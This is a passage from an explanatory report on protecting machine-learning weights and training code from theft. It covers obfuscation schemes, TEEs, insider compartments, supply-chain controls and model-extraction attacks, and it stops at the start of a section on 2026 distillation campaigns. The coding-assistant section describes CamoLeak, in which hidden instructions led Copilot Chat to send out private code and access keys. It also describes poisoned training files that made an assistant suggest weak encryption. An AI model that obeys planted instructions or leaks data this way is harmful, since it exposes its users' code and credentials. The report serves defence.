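W1 = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W2 = [5, 6]

For the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit computes 1 + 2 = 3 and the second computes 3 + 4 = 7. The output is 5 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 57. The owner now disguises the network by swapping the hidden units:

W1 = [[3, 4], [1, 2]] and W2 = [6, 5]

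The hidden units now give 7 and 3, and the output is 6 × 7 + 5 × 3, which is still 57. Every weight has moved, but the thief can run the copy as it is and get the right answer for every input. He doesn't need to recover the original order, which nobody could guess in a layer with thousands of units.

To prevent that, the owner has to leave something the network needs out of the copy. Suppose the owner goes back to the original network, multiplies the first hidden unit's weights by 10 and keeps the 10 secret. That unit now outputs 30, and the stolen copy's output is 5 × 30 + 6 × 7 = 192. An authorised device divides the 30 by 10 before the second layer and gets 57.

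A single secret like this gives weak protection, because a thief who knows one correct answer can solve 5 × 30 / k + 42 = 57 and find that k is 10. Real schemes use many secrets, which have to be stored somewhere.

Software-only schemes keep the model's weights in the app. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including DynaMO, which makes matching changes to pairs of operations so that the right values appear only after both have run. With DynaMO, an attack recovered 52.52% of the weights instead of 98.76%, but memory use rose by 28.1%. Schemes like this have a basic limit, because the app must reassemble the original calculation whenever a legitimate user wants an answer, and the phone's owner can record that calculation as it happens.

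### Keeping the secret in a small TEE

Most phones and laptops have a TEE, which can hold secrets that the device's owner can't easily read. But a phone's TEE usually has too little memory for a large model and can't easily use the GPU. Researchers have therefore tried dividing the work. Some designs run a few sensitive layers in the TEE and leave the rest of the model readable. Others give the GPU disguised weights and have the TEE correct the results after each layer, which takes time because data must keep moving in and out of the TEE. Slalom, an early design that disguised the data sent to the GPU but left the weights readable, needed similar transfers and ran the small image network ResNet-18 about 14 times more slowly than normal.

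Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, reduced the traffic to two exchanges per answer, however many layers the model has. Their system works as follows:

1. The device's TEE sends the model's owner an attestation report and receives a decryption key.
2. The device downloads the encrypted model. The TEE decrypts it, disguises the weights with random masks and puts the disguised model in ordinary memory. This happens only once.
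3. When the user wants an answer, the TEE masks the input and hands it to the GPU.
4. The GPU runs the whole disguised model.
5. The TEE removes the mask from the result and releases only the final answer, without the model's confidence scores.

The two-layer network can show how the masks work. In a simplified version, the TEE picks two secret matrices, P = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], and a secret number, 3. It gives the GPU these disguised weights:

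- first layer: P × W1 × Q = [[5, 13], [4, 10]]
- second layer: 3 × W2 × P⁻¹ = [−3, 21]

For the input (1, 1), the TEE calculates Q⁻¹ × (1, 1) and sends the result, (0, 1), to the GPU. The GPU computes hidden values of 13 and 10, then an output of −3 × 13 + 21 × 10 = 171, which the TEE divides by 3 to get 57. This works because Q cancels Q⁻¹ in the first layer and P⁻¹ cancels P in the second, so the GPU can run both layers without returning to the TEE in between. A thief who feeds the plain input (1, 1) into the disguised model gets 240 instead of 57.

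The phone's owner could break this simplified version by submitting the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reading what the TEE sends to the GPU, which would reveal Q. Amulet multiplies the input by secret matrices on both sides, and its threat model includes an attacker who can submit any input. Mao and colleagues also prove mathematically that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals.

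Real networks also apply functions between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Masking can interfere with this step. If the true hidden values were 3 and −2, the masked values would be 4 and 1, and the GPU would have no negative number to replace. Amulet packs such values into a matrix, performs the step in disguised form, then shrinks the result back to its original shape.

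Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer as an unprotected model. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE, and about 2.2 times faster than the best earlier disguise. Accuracy hardly changed. The tests ranged from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that newer phones can run. There is also a more general reason for caution about such figures. In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce published attacks and defences for on-device models, and found that some performed worse on real models than their papers had reported and others could not be reproduced at all.

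Running the whole model in the TEE may be better where the phone's maker supports it. Huang and colleagues cite TZ-LLM, which lets a phone's TEE use the phone's AI processor. It added 5.2% to 28.3% to the wait for the first token and slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3% to 4.9%. However, app developers still have no widely adopted way to run models like this on phones.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises image networks by splitting their weights. If a weight is 7, for example, the owner can write it as 2 × 3 + 1, give the GPU the 3 and the 1, and keep the 2 in the TEE. For an input of 4, the GPU returns 12 and 4, and the TEE calculates 2 × 12 + 4 = 28, which is 7 × 4. MirageNet does this with kernels, the small grids of weights that an image network slides across a picture. It also shuffles the kernels and adds decoys, whose results the TEE ignores.

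MirageNet's TEE has to reassemble the results of every disguised layer, which gives up Amulet's main advantage. Its speed is also unclear, because the abstract's claim of 16% less overhead than similar schemes still contains a drafting note to replace that figure with the real one. The more efficient version may also have a weakness, because it subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer. This leaves the difference between any two kernels unchanged, and a thief who worked out the shuffling might be able to use those differences.

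Amulet and MirageNet both assume that nobody can read the TEE. That is a strong assumption for a device that an attacker can take apart at home, especially when every customer's phone carries the same model.

### Attacks that start from a public model

Developers often make a private model by fine-tuning an open one, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a thief can get a close approximation of the private model by downloading the open one.

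In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024) used this against designs that keep only part of a model in the TEE. Their attacker copies the exposed layers, fills the gaps with the matching layers of a public model, and retrains the result on a small number of the original model's answers. The resulting models were much more accurate than copies trained on the answers alone.

*Game of Arrows* (2025) extended the idea to language models whose exposed weights are all disguised. Its method, ArrowMatch, compares the direction of each disguised set of weights with the directions in the public model. Suppose the public model contains the pair of weights (3, 4), and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9). The owner multiplies the pair by a secret number, 7, and moves it to a random place in the layer, so the GPU holds (21.7, 27.3).

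Each pair defines an arrow from (0, 0). Multiplying by 7 makes the arrow longer but doesn't turn it, so the thief looks for a public arrow that points the same way. He can measure this with the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For (21.7, 27.3) and (3, 4) it is 0.9996, and for an unrelated pair such as (4, −3) it is 0.03. The disguised arrow is 6.97 times as long as its public match, so the thief divides by 6.97 and gets (3.11, 3.91), very close to the private weights. In a real model each arrow has hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes a false match much less likely.

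This attack needs a related public model, so a fraud model that the bank trained from scratch on its own customers' payments would be much less exposed than a customer-service assistant the bank fine-tuned from Llama.

ArrowCloak, a defence from the same paper, gives the disguised weights random directions. Huang and colleagues report that answers took about 46% longer than with a comparable design without the disguise, and that recovering the true results in the TEE took 40.7% of the running time. Zhang and colleagues proposed a different solution, TEESlice, in which the owner leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the TEE, so the GPU holds no private weights to match. But the owner has to plan for this before training and can't simply apply it to a finished model.

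NNSplitter disguises a model by replacing just 0.002% of its weights (20,000 in a model with a billion) and keeping the true values in trusted hardware. The exposed model's accuracy falls to 10%. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the replacements show up as clusters. A thief who finds them can retrain only those weights.

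### Locking a model to a user, an app or a chip

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang et al., 2026) describes KeyObf, which ties a model to its authorised users without trusted hardware. KeyObf scales weights, much like the secret 10 in the earlier example, then splits each correction into two factors, one stored in the model file and the other unlocked by the user's key. To undo the 10, a device has to multiply by 0.1, so the file might contain 0.5 and the key might unlock 0.2. The owner derives each user's key from a master key, the user's identity and a random value, so they can add customers without changing the model.

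Someone who steals only the model file gets wrong answers from it, but a paying customer has both factors, and KeyObf combines them in ordinary memory. Song and colleagues assume that customers may study the model but won't share their keys. KeyObf is reasonable protection against a lost or leaked file, but it probably adds little against a customer willing to attach a debugger.

MMGuard ties a model to one app. Huang and colleagues explain that the app can unpack the weights correctly only with a key derived partly from its own signature, and that it checks the model's hash against the expected value before using the model. This added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up and worked on 37 of 43 apps. But these checks run on the customer's phone, where the customer can rewrite them.

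A manufacturer can also lock a model to a chip. Huang and colleagues cite a design that alters the first layer's weights and uses special circuits to compensate for the change. With the wrong key, the model's accuracy fell to between 1% and 9.5%. A camera maker that orders its own chips might use this design, but the maker of a phone app could not.

The table shows what a thief who owns the device would have to do to get a working copy.

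| Design | Where the secret is | What the thief has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped hidden units | No secret needed to run the model | Copy the file |
| DynaMO | In the app | Record the app's calculations |
| KeyObf | Split between the model file and the user's key | Obtain a valid key, or record a customer's calculations |
| MMGuard | In the app and its signature | Rewrite or record the app's checks |
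| NNSplitter | In trusted hardware | Find the replaced weights and retrain them |
| Amulet, MirageNet, ArrowCloak | In the TEE | Break the TEE, or find a flaw in the disguise |

### Scrambling GPU memory in a data centre

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) uses obfuscation against a different attacker. An AI company rents servers and trusts the software on them, but fears that somebody else will read the GPU's memory or tap its connection to the main processor. The paper cites two earlier attacks: Hermes, which reconstructed a whole neural network from traffic recorded on that connection, and TunnelS, which copied GPU memory from a neighbouring machine without interrupting the victim's work.

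Serving software stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in the same order every time, which helps both attacks. CloakLM disrupts this pattern by controlling traffic on the connection to leave less capacity for copying, shuffling weights within and between layers, and scattering the blocks across the GPU's physical memory. The legitimate program finds everything through the GPU's address tables and runs at nearly normal speed.

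CloakLM scatters the weights in memory but doesn't encrypt them. If it split a 16-gigabyte model into pieces of 2 megabytes, a thief who copied the memory would have 8,000 pieces, each containing about a million readable weights. Putting them back in order would be difficult without a guide, but for a fine-tuned open model, the thief might be able to match the pieces to the public version, much as ArrowMatch does. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

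The method also needs a secure host, because anyone who takes over the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware can read the address tables and undo the scrambling. CloakLM therefore can't protect an AI company's model on the bank's own servers, where the bank's staff control the host. Confidential computing is designed for that case. The two methods could also be combined. Where confidential mode leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory, scrambling would hinder someone who read the memory chips directly.

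### What cryptographic theory promises

A perfect obfuscator would make having a program's code no more useful than being able to run it on chosen inputs and see the outputs. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. If it worked for a fraud-detection model, someone who stole the file could learn only what a customer with unlimited queries could learn.

Barak and co-authors (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can achieve this for every program. In outline, the proof uses two specially designed programs:

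1. Program A contains two long secret numbers, a and b. It returns b if its input is a, and returns 0 for any other input.
2. Program B takes another program as its input and runs it on a. It returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.
3. Someone who can only ask questions has practically no chance of guessing a, so he can't tell Program A from a program that always returns 0.
4. Someone who has the obfuscated code feeds Program A into Program B and gets 1. If A always returned 0, he would get 0.

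The person with the code has learned something that the person asking questions couldn't, no matter how thoroughly the obfuscator scrambled the code. The full proof merges the two programs into one. The result rules out a universal method, but there could still be a way to protect a particular kind of program. For example, cryptographers know how to obfuscate a simple password check under certain assumptions.

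Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. A thief with an obfuscated version of the two-layer network couldn't tell whether the owner had started from the original or from the one with swapped units. It also hides at least as much as any other obfuscation method that produces a program of similar size. But it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret, since every program that gives the same outputs might reveal them in some form. It also doesn't prevent copying, because a copy of the obfuscated program still runs.

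Cryptographers proposed the first plausible construction of indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) then showed how to build one whose security rests on well-studied mathematical problems. The known methods are far too slow for machine learning. In *5Gen-C* (2017), Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova obfuscated a small cryptographic function with a 64-bit key and 12 bits of input. Obfuscating it took just under four hours, and running the obfuscated function once took about an hour. That function has only 4,096 possible inputs, while a neural network with a billion weights accepts vastly more and performs roughly a billion multiplications for each token or prediction.

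## How can training code and feature-engineering code be protected?

Training code and feature-engineering code are harder to protect than weights because engineers have to read and change them, whereas a server can load encrypted weights without any employee seeing them. Copies of the code therefore end up on laptops, in chat messages and in design documents, and the most valuable part may be an idea that can be explained in a short conversation. Inside a company, protection depends mainly on limiting what each employee knows. If the code has to run on a client's machines, the owner can obfuscate it, but the client can usually work out most of it unless it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

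### What worried RAND's experts

In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen algorithmic insight can be worth more than a stolen model. Stolen weights give thieves one working model, but a training recipe can improve every model they train afterwards if they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. A recipe that put a rival eight months ahead could therefore halve its training costs.

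The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an insight. RAND's earlier work on weights covered 38 of them. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation (drawing out information in friendly conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Most of these wouldn't help anyone steal a 758-gigabyte weight file, but a hidden camera can easily capture a formula on a whiteboard.

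Twenty specialists took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They judged which attacks were feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, staff who can be tricked, and compromised software packages. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than the attacker's skill.

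Human sources worried the participants most. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not realise which details are secret, and no access control can stop people from repeating what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around and succeeded in 91% of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

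These ratings are expert opinions, not counts of real thefts, and the choice of experts may have influenced them. The panel included three specialists in human intelligence but only one in AI research. Still, the panel's main concern fits the public record, in which insiders such as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding feature prominently.

### How compartments tighten

The study's main recommendation is to compartmentalise secrets by dividing them into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups their job requires. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, parallel RAND's scale for weights, and each level adds to the one before. The study illustrates the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data.

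| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker inside her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| ISL1 | She reads the recipe in a repository open to all staff | The whole recipe |
| ISL2 | The other team's leader sends her a summary | The summary |
| ISL3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary without the secret details and sends it through a monitored channel | The summary, and an alert if he requests material from many teams |
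| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her | The summary, in a copy that investigators can trace |
| ISL5 | Staff in a separate, shielded building prepare the summary and hand it over on a storage device | The summary, with no network connection to the other team |

ISL2 probably brings the biggest improvement for the least effort, because Dr Chen gets an answer instead of the recipe. That step relies on managers' judgement. From ISL3, software enforces the boundaries, and from ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At ISL5, an attacker has to mount a separate operation against every compartment.

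Controls on insiders also tighten at higher levels. At ISL3, a company screens new staff, watches for unusual access and limits copying between applications. The last control targets Ding's method of copying Google's documents into a notes application. At ISL4, staff must take holidays, so that a stand-in might notice misconduct. The company can also set canary traps by giving each person a slightly different version of a recipe, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. It would have to choose differences that don't spoil its own experiments. ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site.

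The participants mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the slowdown in research for a particular company. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would slow research. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity also questioned measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which those from the intelligence world mostly considered essential against states.

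If a laboratory's teams ask each other 20 questions like Dr Chen's every week, and each summary takes half a day to write and approve, the work occupies about two researchers full-time. The workload grows if the first answer leads to more questions, as it often does in research.

### Code that has to leave the building

Suppose the bank licenses its fraud system to a smaller bank that wants to run everything on its own servers. The package includes a line of Python, the language most machine-learning teams use:

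`ratio = payments_last_hour / hourly_average_30d`

Another part of the code sets the two time windows to 3,600 seconds and 30 days. The table shows what the smaller bank could recover from each kind of package.

| What the bank ships | Names | Time windows | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code with comments removed and names replaced | Gone, but often guessable | Readable | Readable |
| Python bytecode | Readable | Readable | Usually recoverable with existing tools |
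| Code compiled to machine instructions | Partly readable | Usually recoverable | Recoverable with more work and some errors |
| Encrypted bytecode with a loader | Readable after decryption | Readable after decryption | Usually recoverable after decryption |
| Encrypted code in a confidential virtual machine | Hidden unless the TEE fails | Hidden, but open to testing | Hidden, but open to testing |

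Renaming might turn a line of feature-engineering code into `a = b / c`. The division has to stay, and so do the names of functions from outside libraries, because the program needs them to find those functions. Language models can guess some of the missing names. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested three models on 51 Java projects. The best set-up scored 91.56% at spotting which names had been replaced, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but the models recovered at most 16.42% of the original names exactly.

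The second figure understates how much a reader would learn, because a guess close to the original name can be just as useful. One model suggested `logger` where the original was `log`. The main test of that model also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger set-ups may do better. Scrambling the order in which a program runs its steps hindered the models more than encrypting its text did. In the Claude Code leak, the source map contained the original names, so nobody had to guess them.

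Google already uses a language model to undo obfuscation in JavaScript, according to *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025). The paper also warns that models often produce code that doesn't compile or doesn't behave like the original.

Python normally translates source code into bytecode, a list of simpler instructions, before running it. A company can ship only the bytecode, which leaves out the comments but keeps the names and constants. Chen, Xie and Li (2026), in *Beyond Source*, ran decompilers, tools that turn compiled code back into source, on 204,904 bytecode files from recent Python versions. For all but three files, at least one decompiler produced source code. They did not check that the recovered code always behaved like the original.

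*PyFEX* (2026) describes Python decompilation as often unreliable, but it covers malicious software, whose makers try to defeat decompilers. PyFEX avoids this problem by modifying the Python interpreter to observe the code as it runs. The smaller bank could do the same on its own servers.

Compiling Python to machine instructions with a common tool such as Cython or Nuitka removes more information, but doesn't hide everything. Cython Guidelines' *What Cython is not designed for* warns that text strings and the names of ordinary functions and classes remain visible. According to Nuitka, constants stay readable unless the customer buys its commercial version. A fraudster might therefore find the name `payments_last_hour` without decompiling anything.

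Recovering the formula takes more work. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* that compilation discards variable names and data structures and may rearrange the program's logic. They found that language models can restore much of this for C programs but do far worse with other languages. Cython translates Python into C before compiling it, so it may offer less protection than the result for other languages suggests. *Reverse Engineering Cython Binaries* reports that when one engineer tried to understand a 3D-printer plug-in compiled with Cython, AI models were surprisingly good at reading the decompiled code.

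Decompiled code that looks clean can still behave differently from the original. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, used a language model to tidy the output of Ghidra, a free decompiler. On functions from real software libraries, the share that compiled rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original's behaviour on every test input fell from 74% to 62%. A rival that rebuilt the bank's system this way might get some features subtly wrong, but such errors would hardly matter to a fraudster who only wants to know that the window is about an hour. The smaller bank can also call the compiled code to compute features without understanding it, just as a thief can run a disguised model.

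Another option is to encrypt the bytecode and ship it with a loader that decrypts it as the program runs. Pyarmor, a commercial product, does this and can also tie a program to one machine or set an expiry date. Rapp and Eckardt (2025), in *Unpacking Pyarmor v8+ scripts*, examined malicious software protected with Pyarmor and made its code readable without running it, because the loader contained everything needed to calculate the key. Pyarmor can also compile some functions to machine instructions, a mode analysed in cyber.wtf's *Notes on Pyarmor BCC Mode* (2025). These tools help against casual copying and may help show a court that the owner took reasonable measures, but a determined client can get past them.

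A confidential virtual machine offers the strongest protection for this code, because nobody can read it outside the TEE unless the hardware's security is broken. The bank would encrypt the feature code along with the weights and release the key after checking an attestation report. The code should request more of a card's history than it needs, because a request for exactly 60 minutes of payments would let the smaller bank's database staff see the time window the feature uses.

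This arrangement requires the smaller bank to trust secret code that handles its customers' records and that it can't inspect. The two banks could appoint an outside auditor to read the code, and block every network connection except the one that returns scores. The client also owns the hardware, so the physical attacks on TEEs remain a risk.

### Keeping features on a server

The safest way to hide feature code from a client is to keep it on the bank's server. The client sends each payment to the server, which looks up the card's history, computes the features and returns a score. The server should not return the features themselves. If the client sees that four payments and an average of 0.1 give 40, and that two payments with the same average give 20, it can guess the formula. An explanation such as "too many payments in the past hour" would also reveal the time window the code uses.

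Computing the features remotely adds a delay. Suppose the smaller bank allows 100 milliseconds for a fraud check. Sending the payment to another country and back might take 40 milliseconds, and fetching the card's history another 10. Together, these steps would use half the allowed time.

Dependence on the server may be the bigger drawback. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During an outage, the smaller bank has to refuse payments, accept them unchecked or use simpler rules, and fraudsters may notice. Using the server also means sending customers' records to another company, which privacy rules may restrict.

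As a compromise, the bank could ship only the code for publicly known features, such as the number of payments in the past 24 hours, and compute the unusual ones on its server. The local features would still work during an outage, but the bank would need a version of the model trained to work without the others.

### Feature stores and access by role

Inside the bank, a feature store can reduce the number of people who handle the code. This shared system computes features and saves the results, so teams can request a feature without needing a copy of the code that computes it. One part holds past values for training models, and another holds the latest values for each card so that the scoring service can fetch them in milliseconds.

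The bank can then set permissions by role. The feature team can edit the code, data scientists can read past values but not the code, and the scoring service can fetch values only for the card it is scoring. An outside contractor might see columns labelled F001 to F300 instead of descriptive names.

A data scientist who can also read the raw payments may get around these limits by working out a simple ratio from a few rows. To prevent that, the bank would have to restrict the raw records too, but people often need those to investigate mistakes. A feature store also keeps all the feature definitions in one place, so an intruder with administrator rights could copy them all at once, or change one and affect every model that uses it.

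### Keeping tampered code out of training

A dishonest engineer could add a line to the training script that leaves out known frauds at one merchant. A signature on the finished model wouldn't reveal the change, so the bank has to check the code, the data and the outside software before training starts. The table lists the main controls.

| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
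| Signed commits | Link each saved change to an engineer's private key | A dishonest engineer who signs his own change |
| Two-person review | Requires a colleague to approve each change | A careless reviewer, or two people working together |
| Pinned dependencies | Allow only listed versions of outside packages, checked by hash | A package that was malicious when the bank listed it |
| Reproducible builds | Let two teams build the same program separately and compare the results | Malicious code in the source itself |
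| Signed build records | List the code, data and packages used to make a model | Bad code that passed review |

Signed commits matter because Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, lets people enter any name as the author. Review works only if the server requires it and stops people from approving their own changes or altering them after approval. Changes to the training data need the same review, because relabelling the merchant's frauds as genuine payments could do as much damage as the extra line of code.

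An incident cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues shows how pinning can protect training code. In December 2022, an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, the machine-learning library. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version could get the attacker's package. It collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, where a researcher might well keep training code. Checking the download against a pinned hash of the real package would have blocked the installation.

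Pinning would not have helped against the back door found in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The attacker had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer, so the malicious versions were official releases. A company that had pinned one would have kept using it. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository. Building the tool from each and comparing the results could have exposed the difference.

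Python has a similar gap. A package can contain bytecode that doesn't match its source, so a reviewer may approve harmless source while Python runs something else. The bank can avoid this by deleting any supplied bytecode and rebuilding it from the reviewed source. This should cause little trouble, because Chen and colleagues found bytecode in fewer than 1% of about a million package files from Python's main public repository.

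The bank may be able to reproduce a whole model as well as the software that trained it. With the same data, settings, software and random seed, a second team can often rebuild a set of decision trees exactly and confirm the match by comparing hashes. This is much harder for a large neural network, because small rounding differences on GPUs can add up over training and produce different weights. Repeating the training would also be expensive if the original run cost tens of millions of dollars.

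Signed build records are more practical for large models. The build server, not the engineer, signs a record of what went into the model, and the scoring server rejects any model without an acceptable record. An engineer who trained a doctored model on his own laptop couldn't produce such a record. SLSA, the specification that Google recommends for these records, requires at its third build level that the build steps engineers define have no access to the signing key.

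### Coding assistants

AI coding assistants can bypass many of these controls because they need to read code to be useful. If an assistant runs on another company's servers, each request sends parts of the code to that company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban such assistants for sensitive work from ISL4 upwards. That would be a serious drawback for a company whose engineers mostly direct AI systems, unless it can run a capable model on its own machines.

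An in-house assistant can still leak secrets between teams. If it can search all of the company's code, Dr Chen might ask how to speed up training and get part of the secret recipe in reply. The company can prevent this by letting the assistant search only the files that the person asking is allowed to open. That doesn't work if the company has trained the assistant on the recipe, because the information is then in the weights and the assistant may reveal it to anyone. The company would have to leave sensitive code out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment.

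Outsiders can also exploit an assistant's access. In 2025, a security researcher demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat. He hid instructions in text the assistant would read, which made it send him source code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. The attack didn't require the victim's password, because the assistant already had permission to read the files. Companies can reduce this risk by restricting where an assistant can send data and by keeping access keys out of the code.

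A coding assistant can introduce tampered code as well as leak the bank's own code. Researchers showed in 2021 that specially written files in an assistant's training data could make it suggest weak encryption in chosen situations. Engineers should review an assistant's suggestions as carefully as code from a stranger. If a second copy of the assistant reviews the code, it may have the same flaw as the first, so the bank still needs a person or an independent tool to check the work.

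## What can be copied from a model's answers alone?

Anyone who can query a model can learn something about it, however well its owner protects the file. If the model is small, they may be able to recover every parameter. Researchers have recovered only the last layer of large language models. For these models, the more serious threat is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers. In 2026, Anthropic and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of using millions of answers to distill American models.

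### The last layer of a language model

A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores from a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden state:

scores = W × h

Here h is the hidden state and W is the weight matrix of the final layer. In the smallest LLaMA model, h contains 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference in size leaks information.

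Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, which the final layer turns into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. An attacker sends three prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

The third list of scores is twice the second minus the first. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two, because each list is computed from only two numbers. This tells the attacker that the hidden dimension is 2. On a real model, he keeps sending prompts until each new list is a mixture of earlier ones. This took slightly more than 2,048 lists for an open model whose hidden dimension is 2,048.

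The same lists reveal the final layer, W, up to an unknown two-by-two matrix. The first two lists, written side by side as columns, equal W multiplied by that matrix. The attacker can't remove the matrix, because a model with a different final layer, and hidden states adjusted to compensate, would give exactly the same scores.

Commercial services did not return all the scores, but OpenAI's showed the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens, which is useful for steering a model towards certain words. Suppose the most likely token scores 10 and a rare one scores −3. Adding 100 raises the rare token's score to 97, so it enters the top five with a log-probability of about 0, while the other token's falls to about −87. The attacker subtracts 87 from 100 to find the true gap of 13. An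 attacker can measure four tokens per query this way.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
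| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack exposed only the final layer, which in the smallest LLaMA model holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the calculations in between are nonlinear.

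### Exact recovery of small models

Simple models can be copied exactly. A logistic regression, a common basic fraud model, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A customer can reverse the conversion, so each score gives him one linear equation. With 300 features, the scores for 301 well-chosen payments are enough to solve for the 300 weights and the constant. Keeping the feature code on the bank's server makes this harder, because the customer can't see or directly set the features.

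Neural networks take more work to copy. Many use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output bends wherever a unit switches on. Suppose one unit calculates 2x + 4y − 20, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3. With y fixed at 3, the output is flat until x reaches 4, then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. With x fixed at 4, the output bends at y = 3, then rises by 12 each time y increases by 1. By comparing the two slopes, the attacker learns that the weight on y is twice the weight on x.

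In a network with many units, the attacker must also find each unit's sign. A unit that calculates −2x − 4y + 20 bends in the same places as one that calculates 2x + 4y − 20, but it is active on the other side, and the slopes of the other units obscure which side that is. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 units would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer to find the signs for an image network with about 1.2 million parameters.

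Later attacks need only the final label, such as "fraud" or "genuine". The attacker follows the boundary between the two labels and looks for places where it bends. Carlini and other colleagues recovered nearly a million parameters this way in work published in 2025. Ito, Miura and Todo objected that the number of queries could grow exponentially with the network's depth. *Normal Alignment* (2026) has since introduced a way to find all the signs exactly in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the network's size. Other research is turning to harder targets, such as image networks whose structure the attacker doesn't know (*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, 2026).

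A million parameters is still thousands of times fewer than a typical language model has. Carlini and colleagues also note that language models take words as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount, and that these models contain components the methods can't handle. A small neural fraud model is a more realistic target, but an early attack of this kind, published in 2020, needed about 3 million queries for a network with 100,000 parameters. A customer that sends 10,000 payments a day would need 300 days to make that many queries, and amounts in whole cents may be too coarse to locate the bends precisely.

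### Training a substitute

Distillation doesn't require this precision. The copier collects questions and the model's answers, then trains another model, called the student, to give similar answers. The student can have a different architecture and completely different weights.

A smaller bank that buys fraud scores from a larger one could train a copy of the model without sending any unusual queries. It already submits its real payments and receives a score for each, so after a million payments it has a million training examples. The scores serve as labels, so the smaller bank doesn't have to wait months for customers to report fraud. The larger bank would have trouble detecting the copying because the queries are normal use of the service it sells.

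A competitor copying a language model has to cover many subjects and wants more than final answers. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem, is especially valuable because the competitor can use it to train its own model on the method as well as the result.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

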